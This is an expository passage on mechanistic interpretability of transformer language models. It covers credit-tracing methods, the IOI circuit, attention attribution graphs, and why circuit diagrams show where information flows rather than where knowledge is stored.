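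Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace credit back to the input tokens. Their method, UNPACK, needs no patching, gradients or training. It relies on the residual stream being a sum of component outputs, and on a similarity between heads and MLP layers, which both compute scores, turn them into weights and take a weighted sum of vectors. A head's vectors come from the source positions, while an MLP layer has a fixed vector for each unit, weighted by that unit's activation.

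UNPACK holds all these weights at the values they had in the run and then works backward:

1. It gives each component that writes at the final position its direct credit for the answer.
2. It divides a head's credit among the source positions.
3. It splits each position's share into three equal parts, one each for the head's query, key and value. The query part goes to the components that wrote at the head's own position, and the other two parts go to those that wrote at the source position. Each component's share depends on how much it contributed to the attention score or to the value.
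4. It repeats the process for every component that received credit, until all the credit reaches the embeddings of the input tokens.

In step 2, source position s receives

I_s = I · a_s (v_s · d) / Σₖ aₖ (vₖ · d)

where I is the head's credit, a_s is the attention weight, v_s is the source vector multiplied by the OV matrix, and d is the direction that UNPACK is tracing. At first, d is the direction that raises the answer's logit. Further back, it is the vector that the attention layer wrote.

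In the earlier artificial example, the late copying head had a credit of 3.5, made up of 4.0 from "Mary" and −0.5 from "John". Suppose that only the upstream head shaped the copying head's query and that only the embeddings wrote at the names' positions. The upstream head then receives a third of 3.5, or about 1.17, whereas direct attribution gave it 0. The embedding of "Mary" receives two thirds of 4.0, or about 2.67, and the embeddings of "John" receive about −0.33, so the total is still 3.5.

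Splitting credit equally between query, key and value is a choice. If the query received half, the upstream head would get 1.75. No split of 3.5 can match the effects of removing the components, because those effects add up to more than 3.5. The weights change how much credit each input token ends up with, but not how components rank within the query, key or value branch at a given step.

When positive and negative values nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. UNPACK therefore keeps the denominator's magnitude at or above 80% of the sum of the absolute values. In the example, this would raise the denominator from 3.5 to 3.6 and lower every share by about 3%. Without a minimum, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance, but minimums between 20% and 200% all worked about equally well.

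UNPACK can trace the credit for "Paris" from a head to an MLP layer at the position of "France", and from there to the embedding of "France". But this path doesn't show whether the MLP layer stores the capital. Each MLP unit writes a fixed weight vector, and UNPACK passes all the unit's credit to whatever activated it. The path includes the MLP layer whether the layer looked up the capital or only changed how the model represents "France". For the same reason, the final credits never show that a head's OV matrix stores a fact.

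### Checking the traces against the IOI circuit

Path patching had already established several connections between heads in the IOI circuit, so Chen and colleagues used them as a benchmark. They ran the trace on 100 prompts, starting at heads in the circuit instead of at the logit. Within each branch, they then ranked earlier heads by the credit each received, leaving out those in layer 0.

| Trace starts at | Branch | Earlier heads | Median rank | Found in | Median rank with layer 0 included |
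|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Name movers | Key | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% | 21 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate token | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Induction | Key | Previous token | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The second row is a comparison, and the other rows are connections from the original circuit. S-inhibition heads appeared in the name movers' query branch in every trace, and they usually ranked first. They appeared in the key branch in fewer than half of the traces. This agrees with the finding that S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. A single score for each head couldn't show this difference between the branches.

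The method did less well on individual components in another circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. With layer 0 excluded, the highest-ranked member of each group in the circuit was in the top four. But one of the circuit's input heads for the layer 8 MLP ranked only 31st of 60.

### Credit that appears on every prompt

Chen and colleagues left out layer 0 because its heads rank highly whether or not the model is doing the task. To show this, they compared each IOI prompt with a control prompt that had the same structure but three different names, so there was no repeated name to detect or suppress. The table gives each head's average share of the credit over all three branches.

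| Head | Class in the IOI circuit | Trace starts at | IOI prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Name movers | 13.09% | 16.71% |
| 0.8 | None | Name movers | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | Induction | S-inhibition | 3.01% | 0.25% |

On the IOI prompts alone, head 0.8 looks about nine times as important to the name movers as head 8.6. In the control, which removes the task, head 0.8 gets the same credit, while head 8.6 loses more than half of its share. Chen and colleagues compare layer 0 to a bias term, a constant that contributes to every output.

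Head 0.1 is harder to interpret because it belongs to the circuit but gets even more credit when no name repeats. Its high rank therefore neither confirms nor rules out that it detects duplicates. The comparison also requires a control prompt that removes only the task, and Chen and colleagues had no such prompt for the task with years.

A control can also change how we interpret an input token's credit. When Chen and colleagues traced the credit for predicting "John" rather than "Mary", the second "John" received 7.3% of the positive credit. In the control prompts, a name in the same place received 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The repetition seems to cancel the support that a name would normally get from being copied, so the second "John" may not support the answer despite its positive credit.

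UNPACK measures what components contributed in one run, which may differ from the effect of removing them. Chen and colleagues measured the strength of connections between components in five Pythia models and found that cutting a component's connections generally did more damage when those connections were stronger, with average rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.96.

### Following the signals that direct attention

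In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) study why each head attends where it does. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. It then finds the parts of earlier components' outputs that most support the head's attention to a given position, and removes them one at a time in the calculation until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed parts become the circuit's connections, and the method repeats the search on the heads that wrote them.

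In GPT-2 small, the circuits for IOI prompts fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final position, and name mover 9.9 attended to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, head 9.9 received very different signals, which seemed to reflect the structure of the sentence more generally. So a name mover can do the same copying in response to different signals. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.

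These findings add a role for keys to the original explanation of the circuit. A key can mark a name's place in the pair without any information about the later repetition, and the query can then select that place. Wang and colleagues had thought the keys at the right name were unlikely to matter.

ACC++ can trace a signal that influences attention back to the MLP layer that wrote it, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to write that signal.

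### Attribution graphs

A head or an MLP layer often does several unrelated jobs, so researchers at Anthropic trace credit between smaller parts called features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) obtained features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

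For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the possible next tokens and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Attention weights and normalisation stay fixed at their values from the run, which makes the effects between nodes linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

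where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through residual connections and heads' OV matrices. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers keep only the most influential part. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%.

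This method corrects the main distortion of direct attribution because heads aren't nodes in the graph, so a head that only carries information gets no credit as its source. If an MLP feature at the position of "France" represents the capital and a head carries it to the final position, the graph can show an edge from that feature to "Paris". Further edges can link the feature to its own inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the model, a feature's total influence through the graph predicted the effect on the output better than its direct edge did.

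The graph still doesn't show which weights store the fact. A single feature can write to the outputs of several MLP layers, and its edges combine all these contributions. The transcoder may also compute the same activations differently from the model. In an 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half the test prompts. The graphs correct for these errors with error nodes, but error nodes have no inputs, so any trace that reaches one ends there. For one deliberately garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

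### What the edges hide

An attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, so it shows what information heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show that the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main step of induction.

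The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. When the model answered "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph mainly traced the answer to the "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. A reader could correctly conclude that the model copied a letter, but miss the knowledge that determined which letter to copy.

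An edge can also combine the work of many heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, examined the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2. It took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the connection from features for "large" to the answer "small". They then trained the model further to use as few attention connections as possible, which barely changed its average loss (from 3.48 to about 3.50). In the retrained model, five heads were enough. The task therefore doesn't require forty heads, but the simpler circuit doesn't describe how the original model does it.

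Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, found signs that models spread single attention functions over several heads. They trained a replacement attention layer whose features could each use several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They described the results as preliminary and thought the main unsolved problem was explaining why models attend where they do.

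### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added some of the missing information. If the vectors at the query and source positions are sums of features, a head's attention score splits into contributions from pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · W_QK · kⱼᵀ + remaining terms

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the features at the two positions, each multiplied by its activation. The remaining terms cover biases and what the features don't capture. To show which heads carry an edge, the researchers also used features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and its attention-based part splits exactly into one term per head.

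In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. When the researchers removed this feature from the heads' keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. To get this result, they had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when only a few change.

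In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the option with 1945. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. The head that delivered "B" therefore depended on an earlier computation of which option was right. Kamath and colleagues traced that computation partly to features for 1945 and the end of the war, but could not trace the rest because of error nodes.

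Sometimes the attention pattern itself provides the information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important edges lead back to "banana", but one group of heads attends to it when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Since "banana" appears in both prompts, the word alone can't explain why the answers differ. The QK matrices of these heads may store part of the link between bananas and yellow, or they may only compare the stated colour with one that earlier layers added at "banana".

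This method explains attention scores rather than final attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from all the scores, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

Later work on the multiple-choice head supports the distinction between copying and selection. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the head on ordinary text, where multiple-choice questions are rare. In the examples they studied, its OV matrix always copied content from the position it attended to. Its QK matrix had the more complex role of matching content the model had marked as relevant with a place where that content was needed. They think this is probably one general function, but they checked only a handful of examples.

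Luger and colleagues also found a head whose attention was hard to explain from the words alone. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the countries. When "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A trace that stopped at "a" would not show where the information about Zambia came from.

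Some newer graphs give attention its own nodes. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes how to replace an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active for each token. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, can now generate graphs with such nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. But many graphs still leave out the causes of attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, holds the attention weights fixed and leaves explaining them to future work.

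### Attention as transport in a larger model

A trace describes how information seems to have moved in one run, and patching can test that description by changing the information. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used patching this way in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt paired four languages with letters, then gave a passage in one of those languages and asked for the matching letter. The passage never named its language, so the model had to identify the language before it could find the letter.

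Mazaheri took activations from a run with a passage in another language and inserted them at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. A readout three to five layers later measured how highly the other language's name ranked among the words the model was disposed to produce. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 39 moved this measure by 1.908, and replacing only the attention layer's output moved it by 1.618, 85% as much. None of the MLP outputs Mazaheri tested in these middle layers added to the effect, and replacing the one at layer 39 moved the measure by −0.400.

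The 85% is measured on a logarithmic scale. A change of 1.908 improves the other language's rank by a factor of about 81, and a change of 1.618 improves it by a factor of about 41, so the attention output alone achieved about half the improvement in rank.

The amount of information that attention moved also depended on the question. When the prompt instead asked whether the passage contained a question mark, replacing the attention output at layer 39 changed the measure by only 0.098. A simple classifier could still identify the language from the activations at the end of the prompt, so the information was present in some form. But attention brought in much more of the form that the readout detects when the task needed it.

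In a nonlinear network, the effects of separate patches don't add up to the effect of patching everything together, so the 85% doesn't mean that attention supplied 85% of the information and other components supplied the rest. Path patching could help to separate their contributions, but Mazaheri did not run it.

The experiment also didn't show where the language information came from. Replacing the activations at the last twelve tokens of the passage had almost no effect at the end of the prompt, possibly because every part of the passage reveals its language. The MLP result is similarly limited, because only attention can move information between positions. MLP layers at the passage's own positions may still have identified the language earlier.

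A large change in the readout may have little effect on the answer. Across 80 pairs of prompts, replacing the whole residual stream at layer 39 made the model switch to the letter for the other language in 29 cases. Replacing only the attention output moved the readout almost as far but caused only one such switch. It made the other letter more likely, but only by about a seventh as much as replacing the whole stream did.

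## What a circuit diagram shows and how it is misread

Researchers usually publish the results of such experiments as a diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for the connections between them. The best-known diagram summarises the IOI study by Wang and colleagues. The name movers are the last boxes before the answer "Mary", so a reader could easily assume they store the answer.

### What the boxes and arrows stand for

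The diagram lists the prompt's tokens on the left and gives each one its own residual stream. Attention heads connect these streams, with key and value arrows showing which stream a head reads from and query and output arrows showing which stream it writes to. Each node is a head at a particular token position, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs in GPT-2 small.

Each box in a circuit diagram summarises an experimental result. For a name mover, the result is that patching in activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, using path patching, lowers the average logit difference on IOI prompts. The same procedure could select different heads if the score, the family of prompts or the replacement activations were different.

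The arrows are based on similar replacements. The arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries means that the logit difference falls when the experimenter changes only what the S-inhibition heads contribute to those queries. This drop shows that something on that path affects the answer, but not what it is. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to find the position and token signals.

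An arrow also shows influence through only one of the receiving head's inputs. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the correct name through the S-inhibition heads' values but oppose it through the same heads' keys.

The names on the boxes are interpretations, and they may not hold for other text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had called a previous token head. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The name mover label did better in another of the paper's tests, which swapped the QK or OV matrices of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping the matrices of name mover 10.0 with those of another name mover changed the predictions less than swapping them with those of heads from other classes.

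### What the design leaves out

The IOI diagram contains only attention heads because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers, normalisation or embeddings when they searched for the circuit. The MLP layers still processed the heads' outputs, and path patching credits a head with what later MLP layers do with its output. Suppose a head's output directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference and causes a later MLP layer to add another 2.5. Direct logit attribution would credit the head with 0.5, while path patching would credit it with 3.0.

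MLP layers are prominent in circuits when researchers allow them as nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers made up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, one method produced circuits made almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%). These are different models from GPT-2 small, but the results show that a diagram with only heads may reflect what the researchers chose to test.

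The replacement also determines which functions a diagram can include. With the averages that Wang and colleagues used, heads outside the circuit can still carry the information that a name should come next, but not that a name has occurred twice. If the researchers had averaged over IOI prompts instead, those heads would also have carried information about the repetition, and the heads that detect it might have seemed less necessary.

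The logit difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, so a component that makes the model answer with a name instead of "him" or "the" would not appear in the diagram, however much it contributed.

The diagram is incomplete even for the choice between the two names. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the logit difference should fall by about the same amount in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

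A circuit diagram can pass the basic test of sufficiency, reproducing the model's score, even if it omits relevant heads. The complete 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the full model's, but a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers and some of the weaker heads came within 0.1.

Different diagrams can also describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports on 75 circuits for copying sequences of common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but the connections found for one group usually worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. The model may therefore still use a connection that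 is missing from a diagram.

A component's presence in a circuit diagram does not show that it is specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that, with one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing circuits for other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Which components were in a circuit also depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

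Circuits made of individual MLP units were much more specific to their tasks, but few units recurred from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani conclude that researchers should be more careful about the claims they base on circuits.

### From credit to storage

The mistaken reading of a credited head usually involves four claims:

1. **Credit:** the head adds a large amount to the answer's logit.
2. **Importance:** the model needs the head to give the answer.
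3. **Location:** the answer comes from the head.
4. **Storage:** the head's weights encode the answer.

Each claim after the first needs evidence that the previous one doesn't provide, and the inference breaks down at different points for different heads.

The credit given to the three name movers does not show that they are important, since removing all of them lowers the logit difference by only 5%. It also does not show that the content is located in them, because the name comes from the prompt and the S-inhibition heads determine which name the movers copy. This is true even if the backup heads count as part of the same mechanism and the model needs the whole group.

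Induction heads are more clearly important. When researchers removed them from two models, performance on synthetic sequences fell to chance. But the heads' importance doesn't show that they store the content they copy, because the experimenters made up the sequences and only the prompt links one token to the next.

When a head extracts a fact, the answer does come from the model's weights, but the head's location in the circuit doesn't establish that the fact is stored in that head. The MLP layers before head 16.20 look up an athlete's sport, and the head converts the result into a word. But some heads that map countries to capitals seem to hold part of the link in their own OV matrices. The same kind of box in a diagram could represent either kind of head.

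Readers are especially tempted to take the final steps when removing a few heads has a large effect. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that matter for one ability but not for others in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Setting the outputs of five heads to zero lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 60 percentage points, but lowered its average score on four general tests by only 1 point.

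In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for most of the damage to mathematics. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues found that one tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second. This suggests that the heads move the numbers to where the model needs them, although attention patterns alone can't prove it. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had found for a task but removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. They conclude that the heads are necessary but other critical processing happens elsewhere. They also state that they looked for components that carry out abilities, not ones that store individual facts.

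Their results for smaller models show how misleading it can be to infer from a large drop in accuracy that the removed head stores the knowledge being tested. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, removing a single head reduced accuracy to chance on both WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the inference were sound, that one head would have to store facts about all these subjects. Bair and colleagues suggest instead that the head helps the model answer knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the average score on three other tests, including another set of multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed.

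### Misreadings of the IOI heads

Haklay and colleagues asked language models to describe the IOI circuit from memory, to find out whether the models had memorised the published results. The paper includes GPT-5's full answer, which gets several parts of the circuit wrong.

| Part of the circuit | GPT-5's description | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Pass on the identities of the names | Pass on mainly a position signal |
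| S-inhibition heads | Write against the subject's logit | Act mainly by changing where the name movers attend |
| Head 10.7 | Attends to the subject and lowers its logit | Attends to the right name and lowers its logit |
| MLP layers | Play a relatively minor role | The heads can't do the task without them |

GPT-5 mistakes a signal that directs attention for information about what to write, both for induction heads and for S-inhibition heads. The mistake is understandable for induction heads, because they copy tokens elsewhere. One model's answer from memory doesn't show how often researchers make these mistakes, but it shows that a plausible summary can include the right boxes from the diagram and still get their functions wrong.

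Running experiments doesn't always prevent such errors. Haklay and colleagues also built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it investigate the circuit's heads one by one. In one run, the agent concluded that name mover 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action by attending to the person who isn't acting. This correctly describes where the head attends in a sentence about giving, but it credits the head with a selection that the S-inhibition heads perform.

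The agent could examine the head's attention, project its output onto the vocabulary and patch its activations. By the time head 9.9 acts, the S-inhibition heads have already changed its query, so these tests give the same results whether the head identifies the recipient itself or follows an earlier signal. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two cases by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs, which made the name movers copy the other name. The agent also concluded that the head works only for human names, but most name movers continue repeated sequences of random tokens too.

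*S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the components of circuits into "functional" nodes, which transform information, and "passthrough" nodes, which relocate it with little change. It classes the S-inhibition and previous token heads as passthrough but the name movers as functional, because the name movers selectively amplify certain names in the output. The name movers do amplify those names, but evidence from their OV matrices indicates that they copy whatever they attend to and that the selection happens earlier. One could defend the "functional" label on the grounds that they write a name in a form that raises its logit, but this changes the format without adding information.

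Zheng and colleagues also propose a formula that sorts nodes automatically:

FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

X contains the node's inputs at all token positions, Y contains its outputs, and Sim lists how similar the vectors at each pair of positions are. A head that only copies can score highly, even though a high score counts as evidence that the node transforms information. Suppose every pair of input vectors has a similarity of 0.2, and a head copies the first token's vector to every position. All its outputs are then identical, with a similarity of 1, so the score is (1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4. If the head instead copied each token's vector to its own position, the score would be 0. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish moving information between positions from transforming it.

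### Diagrams of stored knowledge

IOI prompts contain the answer, so a careful reader has reason to doubt that the circuit stores it. The distinction between storing and moving the answer is less obvious when the answer has to come from the weights. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew circuits for facts and other associations in GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They treat a circuit as "an accurate representation of a specific area within the transformer's knowledge storage". But they also write that they focus on the flow of information, unlike earlier work on where knowledge is stored.

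To build a circuit, they considered each connection e between components in turn, set what it carries to zero and calculated

S(e) = log p(answer) − log p(answer without e)

They permanently removed each connection whose score was below a threshold. The remaining connections are those whose removal makes the answer less likely, whether they come from components that store the fact or only carry it.

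Yao and colleagues then ran each circuit by itself and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits scored 0.73 on average for the facts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On other facts of the same types, the circuits scored 0.47 and the full model 0.44. Random circuits of the same size scored 0. For the languages of countries, the circuit scored 0.75 and the full model 0.16. They suggest that the circuits contain the relevant knowledge and that other components had added noise.

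A circuit could pass the top-ten test without storing which language is spoken in each country. If it raised the logits of common languages regardless of the country, "French" would often be in the top ten for France, along with "Spanish" and "German". Relation heads in Pythia 2.8B would pass in this way because they raise the logits of many answers of the right type. A stricter test would check whether the circuit ranks "French" above other languages for France and "Spanish" above other languages for Spain.

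A circuit that passed that test would support a claim about storage. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, and zeros from the rest of the model can't supply it, so the link between France and French would have to be somewhere in the circuit's weights or the embeddings. But the circuit for this relation has 329 connections, and the test wouldn't show which component stores the link.

An example from Yao and colleagues shows how hard it is to determine one component's role. For "The official language of France is", the diagram includes an arrow from head 14.7 to the MLP layer in layer 17, after which "French" becomes the most probable token. According to earlier studies, a head like this moves "France" to the last position, and an MLP layer then turns it into "French". Yao and colleagues found that the head's output already favoured "French" and that "France" had a probability close to zero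 at the last position, so they reclassified it as a head that extracts the answer.

Both interpretations fit the same arrow. Although "France" has a low probability, the head could still carry the country in a form that a projection onto the vocabulary can't detect. Even if the head does write "French", the arrow doesn't show whether it copies, selects or maps.

Another example separates storage from delivery more clearly. Asked for Malaysia's currency, the model answered "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words had gained support before layer 15, so the right answer was apparently available, but a mover head in that layer extracted the wrong one.

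Yao and colleagues also edited a fact and compared the circuits before and after. Before the edit, head 15.3 wrote "controller", a word from the prompt. After they edited an MLP layer's weights, the head wrote "Intel", the new answer, although its own weights had not changed. They conclude that such edits may add signals to a circuit without altering what the model stores. This makes it harder to defend their description of the circuit as an area of knowledge storage when it is applied to the heads. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later study of factual errors, summarises their idea more cautiously, as the hypothesis that cooperation among components reveals a model's implicit knowledge.

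### What circuit authors claim

Researchers who draw circuits can reply that they never claimed to show storage. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as responsible for the flow of information that connects "Mary" to the prediction. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a faithful circuit as capturing the critical flow of information among components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, defines a circuit's edges as representing information flow or transformation.

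The reply is convincing for the IOI study, which also states that MLP layers need further investigation. Geva and colleagues were similarly careful about factual recall, explaining that blocking attention tests where critical information travels, not where it is located during a run. They based their claim that early MLP layers and some heads store facts on separate experiments with MLP outputs and an analysis of the heads' weights.

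The reply works less well for Yao and colleagues, who describe the same diagrams in terms of storage and flow. It also doesn't solve the problem for readers, because an arrow labelled as information flow can represent a name, a position or a complete fact. A diagram would be easier to interpret if its caption gave the score, prompts and replacement used to produce it, and listed the components the researchers hadn't tested.

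| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head writes the answer | Its output raises the answer's logit, and removing that direct contribution lowers it |
| The model needs the head | Performance falls when researchers remove the head together with its likely backups |
| The head chooses the answer | The choice stays the same when researchers replace the earlier signals that could direct the head's attention |
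| The circuit is specific to the task | Removing it harms this task much more than unrelated tasks |
| The circuit contains the fact | The circuit alone ranks the right answer above others of the same type, and neither the prompt nor the replaced components could supply it |
| The head's weights store the fact | The head keeps writing the old answer when researchers change the fact in the vector it reads, and editing its weights changes answers in other question formats |
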